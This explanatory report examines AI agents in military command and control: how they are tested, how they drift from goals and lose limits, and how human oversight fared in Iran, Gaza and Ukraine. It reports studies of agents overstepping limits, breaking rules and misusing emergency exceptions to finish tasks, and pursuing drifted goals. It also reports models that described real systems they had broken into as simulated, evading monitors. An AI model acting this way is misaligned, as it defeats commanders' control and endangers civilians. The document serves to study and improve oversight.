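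Armies work hard to produce officers who react this way. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller et al., 2024) describes how the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke developed interchangeable officers who could predict one another's actions without communicating. The researchers, who work for the US Army, think many habits of today's headquarters evolved for the same purpose. Staff repeat and rephrase information and work out ideas as a group, which gives them enough understanding and trust to act together under stress. The researchers warn that projects that add technology often replace these habits.

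A lieutenant has had much the same training as the colonel giving the orders, and knows without being told that an order to hold a bridge doesn't include shelling the houses beside it. Developers train the language model inside an AI agent on far more writing about war than any lieutenant could read, but the agent has never worked with that colonel.

The lieutenant also remembers the briefing and why the convoy mattered. An agent works from its context, the text the model receives each time it chooses an action. The context usually includes the order, recent messages and a record of earlier steps. When the record gets too long, software often replaces it with a summary, and the agent then acts without whatever the summary left out.

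A lieutenant in doubt can ask, but an AI agent can do so only if engineers have given it a way to ask and someone is there to answer. Many agents are also instructed to keep going until the task is finished. Lieutenants know that they may have to explain a bad decision to a court martial. Fear of blame leads some officers to hide mistakes or do nothing, but it makes most people hesitate before breaking a rule to finish a job. An agent has no career to lose, and the nearest equivalent is the scoring it went through in training. If that scoring rewarded finished tasks, it may make the agent more likely to break a rule to finish one.

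### Eight assumptions behind military testing

The Department of War has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for its Agent Network. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods could support such promises. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test underlying the practices, all of which AI agents weaken.

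The main concern is whether test results still apply in the field. To justify trust in a system, its testers need to state what must be true of it, support that claim with test evidence, and argue that the evidence applies to the system in use. Even if an agent passes every required test, that argument can fail because the conditions or the agent have changed since testing.

Three of the assumptions are that testers can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections beforehand. Testers can't try every case, so they sort cases into classes and test one from each. Suppose an agent that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between two rear areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and test only the harmless one.

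Another three assumptions are that repeated tests give comparable results, that old results stay valid until someone changes the system, and that the objective stays fixed. An agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships might pass its notes from one watch to the next. If the notes mix sightings with the agent's own inferences, the officer coming on watch can't tell them apart. The agent's behaviour also changes as the notes accumulate, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest.

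Testers also assume that parts which work separately will work together. Separate agents might plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan could be sound on its own, but the three could assume different positions and timings for the same troops, and the fault would appear only when someone combined them. Combining models can also make them less safe. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

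The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. This fails if, for example, an agent reassigns units faster than officers can check the changes. Richard and colleagues identify this problem and call supervision the largest gap, but they do not assess methods for solving it. Doing so would require experiments on people, which the practices they reviewed don't cover. It would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, because nobody can judge whether an officer trusts the agent too much without knowing how good it is.

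For the other three groups, they set out ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

| Group | Narrower claims |
|---|---|
| Describing the system beforehand | The agent is fit for one defined role and setting. Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules. |
| Stability | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They can trace its cause and judge whether it was warranted. Corrections reach every part of the system in time. |
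| Parts working together | Testers have measured how the whole departs from its parts. They can observe what passes between agents, trace a failure to its origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the whole. |

The study reviewed public documents, so classified programmes may already do better. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and did not test any agents. Many of the methods they suggest come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The ten claims are therefore closer to a research programme than to a checklist an armed force could complete today.

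### Initiative or a misreading of intent

The hardest case in the study concerns an agent that coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as the situation changes. The agent may have made a justified change in response to new intelligence, as its users hoped, or it may have misinterpreted the commander's intent. An observer sees the same new list of priorities either way. Each lower level receives new tasks based on that list, so a misreading can spread through the whole force before anyone recognises it.

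In an invented example, a division is withdrawing over two river crossings, and its commander's intent is to keep the enemy from cutting off the withdrawal. At 02:00 an AI agent moves an air-defence battery from the southern crossing to the northern one. It may have done so because a report received at 01:50 put enemy helicopters on a course for the north, which would be a good reason. Or it may have been treating "protect the withdrawal" as "protect as many vehicles as possible", since most of the division's trucks are queuing in the north. In that case it has abandoned the southern crossing, where the only unit able to hold the next defensive line is still waiting. The battery's officers receive the same order either way, so they cannot tell from it which reason the agent had.

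Logs could rule out some explanations. A useful log would record each source the agent consulted and when, which stored notes it used, and every action it took. If the agent never opened the 01:50 report, the report can't explain the move. If it did open the report, the log still couldn't establish whether the report led to the move, because it would record only what information the agent had available.

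Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning can mislead readers. According to research cited by Richard and colleagues, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged could raise the false-positive rate of AI judges by up to 90 per cent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a similar weakness in September 2026 when it investigated incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Monitoring software that relied on written reasoning would have missed one incident, because the model had described its surroundings as simulated.

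An officer could also ask the agent to explain itself. Anthropic's investigators stopped recorded runs partway through and questioned the models. Claude Opus 4.7 said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to access a real company's system. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered such a system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. "Which line of the order allows you to leave the southern crossing?" is therefore probably a better question than "Is this within my intent?" But a model might give way to any pointed question, even when it had acted correctly, so testers would need to ask the same question about moves they knew were justified and compare the answers.

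The best evidence would come from rerunning the decision with one fact changed. Engineers can record everything an agent received and replay it later. If they removed the helicopter report, an agent that had responded to it should leave the battery in the south, while one that was counting vehicles would still move it north. If they kept the report but put most of the trucks in the south, the first agent should move the battery north and the second should leave it in the south. They would have to repeat each version many times, because agents vary from run to run. If the battery moved in 46 of 50 runs with the report and in 5 of 50 without it, the report was very probably the reason.

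Such a test can only distinguish between explanations that someone has thought of, and the commander at 02:00 has no time for a hundred replays. Finding the cause also does not settle whether the move was right. The commander might have wanted to keep the battery in the south wherever the helicopters went, because losing the unit there would mean losing the next battle. If nobody recorded that preference, it cannot be recovered from a log or replay. An order could therefore mark the priorities that an agent may rearrange on its own. Before making any other change, the agent would have to report the new fact and the part of the intent that it affects.

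### Do agents keep their goals?

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift, the departure of agents from their assigned goals over long tasks. In an early experiment, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each run had one goal, such as maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The models then received emails and news articles containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no instruction to change goals. All four models drifted to some degree. On a scale from 0 for no drift to 1 for the most, models told simply to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions reduced drift significantly.

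Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly through 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from an older model, GPT-4o mini, that had already drifted from the goal. Several continued the drift, and others identified the correct goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the trading tests. The same situation would arise in a headquarters if one agent took over another's plans and records at a change of watch.

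In another test, the researchers changed the goal in a model's standing instructions partway through without sending a message about it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A headquarters that amends an order in a database should therefore announce the change to its agents and check that their actions change too.

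Short tests of obedience did not predict these results well. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its standing instructions when a user's message contradicted them, yet it drifted in several of the long tests. Results also depended on the setting, and most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they had the simpler task of ordering a queue of patients.

The emergency-room test also shows that a drift score doesn't measure whether an order should be followed. The assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. A model that gave in scored worse, although many people would say it had behaved better. The score measures only how closely an agent follows an order, but human subordinates are supposed to object to some orders.

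### Do agents keep their limits?

An agent can keep its goal but lose the limits on how to pursue it. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this at the Chinese company Tencent, using five models in 1,800 simulated runs of tasks such as managing mailboxes, databases and purchases. The researchers varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent's context still contained its limits, and whether an unauthorised action was possible. The agent always had a permitted way to do the task.

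When the limits were missing and an unauthorised action was possible, agents acted without authorisation in 55 per cent of runs in the main experiment and in 62 per cent across ten further kinds of task. When the researchers restored the limits, the rate fell to zero. Agents given a summary of their earlier work broke the limits 87 per cent of the time if the summary omitted them, and never if it kept them.

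Ying and colleagues removed the limits deliberately, so their rates don't show how often ordinary summaries would lose them. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports, from tests on seven families of models, that ordinary summaries do lose limits. In its example, an assistant with a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer, but sends it after software has summarised the assistant's history. Because such a summary is meant to help an agent continue its current task, it can easily leave out an old prohibition. In a military operation, a rule given at midnight against firing near a shelter could be missing from the agent's context by dawn.

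A larger experiment from the South Korean company Naver suggests that keeping the limits in the context does not solve the problem. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying a bill that lacked a second signature. In some runs the user stated the rule, and in others it appeared only in an internal document. The researchers also varied whether the model was told to finish the task, with up to six reminders if it stopped early. The table gives the average share of runs in which models broke the rule.

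| Where the rule appeared | No instruction to finish | Instruction to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3 per cent of cases where agents were told to finish the task and broke a rule from a document, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool. In a sample examined more closely, 89 per cent of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents most often broke the rule by using an emergency procedure when its conditions were not met. The rate of rule-breaking ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, so an average is a poor guide to any particular system.

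The two experiments are compatible because the agents in the Tencent study could finish their work within the limits, while those in the Naver study had to choose between the rule and the task. Reminding an agent of its limits may be enough when the mission can succeed within them. It is much less reliable when the limits conflict with the mission, which is when a commander most needs the agent to obey them. The Naver agents also had no one to ask, like a unit whose radio link the enemy has jammed.

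These were simulated offices, and a military system might use better models or more specific training. But military orders share the features that caused trouble. They emphasise completing the mission, and many of their limits are in annexes, rules of engagement and airspace plans instead of the mission statement. A commander can reduce the risk with little effort by repeating the most important limits in the order itself.

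Testers also can't rely on asking a model whether an action would be wrong, because it may still take an action it judges to be wrong. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets and found constraint violation rates from 0.0 to 62.8 per cent, with some models later judging their own conduct unethical.

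Anthropic's investigation adds evidence from outside the laboratory. The company's models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, clearly described what it encountered as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. But when investigators showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. This suggests that a limit may fail if applying it depends on an agent's own reading of the facts. An agent ordered to attack only military vehicles might, once it had begun an attack, similarly explain away signs that a truck was civilian.

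Reminders of the task's limits helped only briefly. Claude Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when investigators inserted one just before it acted, but 40 per cent of the time when they inserted it three turns earlier. When its instructions allowed it to give up without penalty, another model abandoned its task in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. Commanders should therefore tell an agent how to report that the mission can't be done within its limits, and that doing so is acceptable. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

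### A bounded mission

The simplest remedy is to limit what an agent is approved to do, and where. Makers of self-driving cars define the road, weather and speed conditions in which a vehicle may operate, then test it within those limits. Richard and colleagues suggest doing the same for command. For instance, an armed force might approve an agent to propose supply routes behind the front line in one theatre, without making any claim about its ability to plan attacks. The drone-team order applies the same principle to weapons by restricting them to a small area, a short period and a few target types.

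Conditions in war are harder to list than roads and weather, and an enemy can change them deliberately. For example, a supply agent tested with accurate reports of damaged bridges might receive false ones. Someone has to notice when the agent is operating outside its approved conditions, which may be difficult if they rely on the agent for information. Narrowing the mission also reduces the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

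### Rules that separate software enforces

A separate program can check each action an agent proposes against fixed rules before the action takes effect, so the rules still apply if the agent loses track of them or reinterprets them. The checker might block any order that moves a unit assigned to the main attack unless the commander has approved it. Engineers can do the slow work of verifying the rules before deployment, so each check during an operation takes very little time.

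This is probably the best answer to the failures in the Tencent and Naver experiments, because it works regardless of what the agent's context contains or how strongly its instructions stress finishing. But a checker can enforce only rules that engineers can define using the data the checker has. "Do not move this battery without approval" is easy to check, but "Do not leave the southern crossing exposed" would require a definition of "exposed". Even then, the agent could leave the crossing open by moving other units that no rule mentions.

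The checker also depends on accurate data, so a rule against striking civilian vehicles won't protect a bus that the target database lists as a missile launcher. Agents in the Naver experiment often used emergency exceptions when they shouldn't have, so the checker would have to confirm independently that an emergency existed, or require a person to confirm it.

### Repeated trials

An agent may act differently the next time it does a task, so one successful test is weak evidence of how it will behave. Testers should run the same task many times with the same model, tools and stored notes, and record the agent's steps as well as its results. This gives them a range of normal behaviour, which they need to tell whether a later change is drift or ordinary variation.

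The number of trials matters more than people tend to expect. If an agent breaks no rules in 20 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without a violation. Even then, an agent that broke a rule in 1 per cent of its decisions and made 200 decisions a day would break a rule about twice a day.

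Repeated trials also cover only the conditions tested, while an enemy will look for others. Variation between runs can hide real differences between designs. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent ways of coordinating several agents, which found that seven had reported effects smaller than this normal variation. An armed force choosing among such designs could easily pay more for one that was no better.

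### Retesting in service

Agents that keep notes change while they are in use, so some evidence can come only from watching them work. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests, regularly give it a sample of the real inputs, and compare its decisions with those of the agent in service. If the two start to choose different supply routes, someone investigates.

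But the agent in service should sometimes differ from the frozen copy, for example when it has learned which roads flood. A difference shows only that the agent has changed, so a person still has to judge whether the change is good. Nobody yet knows how large a difference should trigger a retest. Some monitoring software keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, which reduces false alarms but can also make slow drift look normal. Comparing the agent with the frozen copy helps reveal such drift because the copy doesn't change.

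An error can also persist after it has been found. Suppose headquarters cancels a dawn attack and the coordinating agent deletes it from the plan. An agent that schedules artillery may still have "attack at dawn" in a summary it received an hour earlier. Engineers are developing ways to trace which notes and plans came from a cancelled order, but the artillery could fire before the correction reached every copy. Testers should measure how long a cancellation takes to reach the last agent, and commanders should know that figure before they rely on calling an operation off.

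### Approval that expires

Because evidence about an agent goes out of date, Richard and colleagues want its approval to end under set conditions. Approval might lapse after a fixed period, when the agent gets a new model, a new data source or another agent to work with, or when its behaviour changes markedly. Someone would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty and decide whether to renew approval. Medical-device regulation has a more flexible version, in which the regulator approves a limited range of changes beforehand.

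An expiry date on an agent's approval forces someone to review it, but doesn't produce the evidence they need. If testing takes six weeks and the agent changes noticeably in two, its approval will always rest on old results. Approval could also expire in the middle of a battle. A force that had given up the staff who used to do the agent's work would then have to fight without the agent or those staff, or extend the approval without a test. To make expiry credible, the force would need to keep enough trained people to carry on without the agent, and practise doing so.

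## What oversight looked like in recent wars

Tests and exercises leave out much of what makes oversight hard, such as exhaustion, fear and pressure from superiors. The wars in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine included all of these, but the armed forces involved have published little about their use of AI. For each war, this section covers what the software did, who approved attacks and how quickly, what senior leaders could see, what went wrong, and how good the evidence is.

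### Iran: 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, the software that combines sensor data and ranks targets for American forces, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but this is not the time spent reviewing each target, because many people worked at once and US Central Command had reviewed targets before the war began.

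Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee on 14 May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). In spoken remarks, Stanley said the strikes took place over 38 days, which works out to about 340 targets a day.

The same written statement says that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. The figure in seconds probably refers to searching data and matching weapons to targets, and the figure in hours to coordinating the results across a large command, since they can't both describe the whole process. Stanley defined neither figure, and neither shows how long an officer had to examine a target before approving it. The statement also gives no error rate.

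Senior leaders could see a great deal. Stanley described Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" that serves everyone from a forward operator to the president, with hundreds of people using shared information at once. But errors are shared too, so if the database lists a school as a naval building, both the operator and the president see the wrong label.

The military's answer to who approved the strikes is Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision. At the May hearing, Representative Sara Jacobs pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers individual weapon systems but not software like Maven, which is used earlier in the process. According to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*, Stanley replied that policies on lethal force that predate military AI still apply, and that operational commanders are responsible for following them. Asked how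 the department builds protection of civilians into its AI tools, Stanley first said that this was other offices' responsibility. When Jacobs pressed, Stanley said that the risk of civilian harm came up "every day" in evaluating tools, and that the aim was better decisions as well as faster ones.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American strike destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children died.

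The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards navy base, which was a lawful target. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers disappeared, and the building gained three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and markings for a sports field on its asphalt. The school had had an online presence for years, and its civilian use was visible in publicly available satellite images. An officer could therefore have learned of that use well before the last few minutes leading up to the strike.

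The most detailed explanation is outdated intelligence. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database's automated replacement is years behind schedule.

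This kind of mistake also happens without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff misidentified the building, and the databases that should have caught the error listed the embassy at an old address. The way people set up software can make outdated records more or less dangerous. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this type let planners choose their data sources and can flag old data for further checks. If outdated data did enter the system, the institute considers that a preventable configuration failure.

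The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials repeatedly disregarded them for "expediency". This account and that of the lost note can both be true, because an alert may show only that a record is old, whereas the analyst had recorded what had changed. The two accounts call for different remedies. Linking the databases would have delivered the note, but an alert that people can dismiss needs either enough staff to act on it or a rule that blocks the strike until someone does.

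American doctrine already has a suitable but optional check called target vetting, in which specialists test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command vetted targets here, and that a former senior intelligence official considered skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign unthinkable.

The third explanation is over-reliance on AI. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. A partisan newsletter relayed this under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which goes well beyond the report, since Bloomberg listed AI as one of four factors. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also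 reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Others doubt that AI was to blame. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the error probably reflected ordinary human failure, not new technology. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

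A person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on software. To judge whether that happened at Minab, investigators would need to know whether Maven raised the building's priority or only passed on a database entry, whether the approving officer opened a recent image, and how many other targets that officer handled in the same hour. Nobody has published this information. The 2024 Pentagon figures that critics often quote are little help, because they measure how well software recognises objects in images, and the known error at Minab was in a written record. In those figures, as reported by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions.

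Policy may also have played a part. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which added more detailed planning, maps of civilian activity and investigations after strikes. Mapping civilian activity around the naval base might have revealed the school. The Trump administration abandoned the plan, as Newswav's *Trump officials scrapped Pentagon blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* describes. Critics of such plans had argued that the armed forces already built the laws of war into their planning, and that further review made troops less effective in battle. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the department's handling of civilian harm. Amnesty International USA welcomed the report in *Inspector General’s Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026), saying it confirmed Amnesty's warnings about the cuts.

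### Nine months without a published finding

A preliminary military inquiry had concluded by 11 March that the United States was responsible for the strike, The New York Times reported. The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, so that nobody involved in the strike would judge it. Members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. An American official told CNN that the investigation was delayed because investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, as KEYT also reported.

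More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released any findings. It also quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. So far, outsiders have had to rely mostly on leaks to examine this strike.

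Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures without waiting for publication, and it now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts want software to compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. That would probably have flagged the school, which was easy to find online. It would also produce more alerts, and if CNN's sources are right, people had already learned to ignore the ones they had. Palantir has also responded, and by November it was stressing civilian protection in its sales pitch. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) interprets this as preparation for a divided Washington.

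### The September hearing on the pace of targeting

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body co-chaired by a Democrat and a Republican, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or its suppliers.

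In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses argued human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, and that critics warned targeting may happen faster than people can authenticate targets. Some of the witnesses' organisations had made the case at greater length earlier in the year. Besides calling for a moratorium, Human Rights Watch asked governments in June to disclose how they already use AI in their use of force. Steven Feldstein of Carnegie, one of the five witnesses, wrote in May that the scale of AI-enabled warfare in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians (Feldstein, 2026, *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*).

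According to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), decision-support systems increase the number of lawful targets a force can find and attack. Civilian deaths could therefore rise even if the software were at least as accurate as the analysts it replaced.

Defenders of the technology have a good argument about Minab. The building did not move, and staff had years to correct its entry. Several slow, manual reviews missed the error, and software that checked every record against public maps might have done better. Stanley had made the argument more generally in May, telling the subcommittee that AI and humans each make mistakes alone and that combining them should reduce collateral damage. Faster targeting also frees staff time, which a commander can use to recheck schools, hospitals and anything else near a base.

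Neither side has shown whether Central Command spent the time that way, which is the central question. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, blames the people in charge of verification. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and described targeting as a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. If he is right, the United States sped up the part of targeting that software does well while the supply of people who could check the results was shrinking. In that case, the critics' worry about pace holds even though the software did not cause the shortage.

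### Gaza: twenty seconds a name

The shortest reported human reviews of AI-recommended targets come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI during the war. They said that Lavender, an AI system that rates people by their suspected links to armed groups, had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army had checked a sample and knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

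One person spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could review them all in about 206 hours. At five minutes each, the review would take more than 3,000 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. Checking for a man's voice or face would remove a woman who had acquired a militant's phone, but not a male relative, a neighbour or a civil servant with the same name. The review may therefore have missed most of the errors even if it worked as designed.

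The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and Israeli directives. The two accounts contradict each other on what the list was for. Their claims about human review are easier to reconcile, because an army can require independent verification and still have officers who spend only 20 seconds on it.

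The claim about timing has since appeared in many places, but the original evidence is still the accounts of a small number of anonymous officers. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* says that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on each target, and Responsible Statecraft describes "a few seconds of rubber-stamping" and cites +972. The officers had direct knowledge and described practices that reflected badly on themselves, which makes them more credible, but their accounts can't show how common a 20-second review was.

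Later reporting focused more on the rules than on the software. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law. The officers who spoke to +972 had likewise said that the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and that it bombed suspects at home because they were easier to find there. Under those rules, strikes would have killed many families even if the target list had been perfectly accurate.

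Senior commanders also exercised control through these rules. They set the number of acceptable deaths and the kinds of target in advance, and officers below them applied those limits thousands of times. Supporters of meaningful human command recommend this kind of delegation, and its use here shows how much the results depend on the limits chosen. Published accounts contain little about whether the commanders could see how quickly officers were approving names.

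### Ukraine: small teams and the last stage of flight

In Ukraine, a drone team of a few people often decides whether to attack: a pilot, someone to navigate or watch a second screen, and someone to prepare the drones. Such teams get much of their information from Delta, a Ukrainian system that puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared digital map. A team can see a vehicle that another unit has spotted and attack it within minutes, without sending a request up to a general and waiting for an answer.

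Higher headquarters still assign teams to sectors, distribute drones, allocate radio frequencies and try to stop friendly units jamming each other. Senior leaders also review strikes afterwards and influence which targets teams choose next. Under a points scheme that the BBC described in July 2025, units upload video of their strikes, officials in Kyiv check it, and the units exchange the points they earn for new equipment. If the government raises the number of points for killing infantry, teams have a reason to hunt infantry even without an order.

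Jamming moves part of the decision from the team to the machine. A radio-controlled drone becomes hard to steer near its target, where jammers are strongest and the signal is weakest because the drone is flying low. Many drones therefore have software for the last stage of flight. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to its shape, and the drone keeps flying towards it if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

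Finding a target is much harder for software than following one that a person has chosen. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Air Force Times reports that the risk of collateral damage is another reason Ukrainian companies are cautious. Matviyuk's figure is for machines that look for targets themselves, whereas Bondar's figures are for machines that finish what a pilot started.

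A pilot's decision to attack can become outdated before the drone hits. A drone that loses its link one kilometre from a truck and flies at 20 metres a second will hit it 50 seconds later. If soldiers climb out and surrender in that time, or the truck turns out to be carrying wounded people, the pilot may not know and could not stop the drone. The delay is short compared with a weapon that searches for targets for hours, and the pilot still made a judgement about a particular truck, but a working link would have let the pilot call off the attack during those 50 seconds.

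Some units avoid the gap by steering drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits range and can snag, but the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. At the May hearing, Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said that a fibre-optic drone had won the first round of an American competition, in which five Ukrainian companies took part and drones flew more than 300 sorties. An army facing jamming can therefore sometimes buy fibre-optic drones instead of leaving its drones idle or letting them act alone.

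The United States is buying drones on a large scale before it has settled how to command them. Petraeus wrote in Foreign Affairs that "no Joint doctrine for autonomous formations yet exists". When a congressman read this line out at the hearing, West agreed that the armed forces needed such a doctrine and said that work on it was under way.

Outsiders can watch thousands of videos of drone strikes in Ukraine, but units and governments choose which ones to release, and they rarely release footage of misses. Manufacturers supply many of the figures and have products to sell. The evidence therefore shows clearly what drone teams can do, but is a poor guide to how often they hit the wrong person.

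### Data, policy, tempo and review

| | Iran | Gaza | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Combined data, ranked targets, proposed weapons | Rated people and listed buildings | Held a drone on its target in the last stage of flight |
| Who approved | Commanders, according to the US military | Intelligence officers, within limits set from above | The drone team, before the link failed |
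| Time for review | Unpublished | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | As long as the link lasts, then none |
| What senior leaders could see | A shared map, up to the president | Unclear, though they set the limits | A shared map, and video afterwards |
| Main reported failure | A school in the database as a naval building | Cursory checks of a list with known errors | Camouflaged targets missed, and pilots cut off before impact |
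| Evidence | Testimony, leaks and public images | Anonymous officers and an official denial | Selected video and manufacturers' figures |

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether changing each one alone would have prevented the harm. At Minab, a correct database entry would almost certainly have saved the school, with or without AI and at any speed, so the data failure was the most basic one. Mandatory vetting would probably have saved it too, so policy also failed. If someone dismissed an alert, the review failed as well. Slowing the campaign down would have helped only if someone had used the extra days to look at the building, which nobody had done effectively in the seven years after the analyst's note.

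Tempo matters more in Gaza, where an officer with 20 seconds per name could not have found most of the errors, however well-intentioned. But an hour per name would not have changed how many civilians the army was prepared to kill along with a correctly identified militant, because that was a matter of policy. In Ukraine, enemy jamming can cut off the pilot's control for the last few seconds even when the review is sound and the data is fresh.

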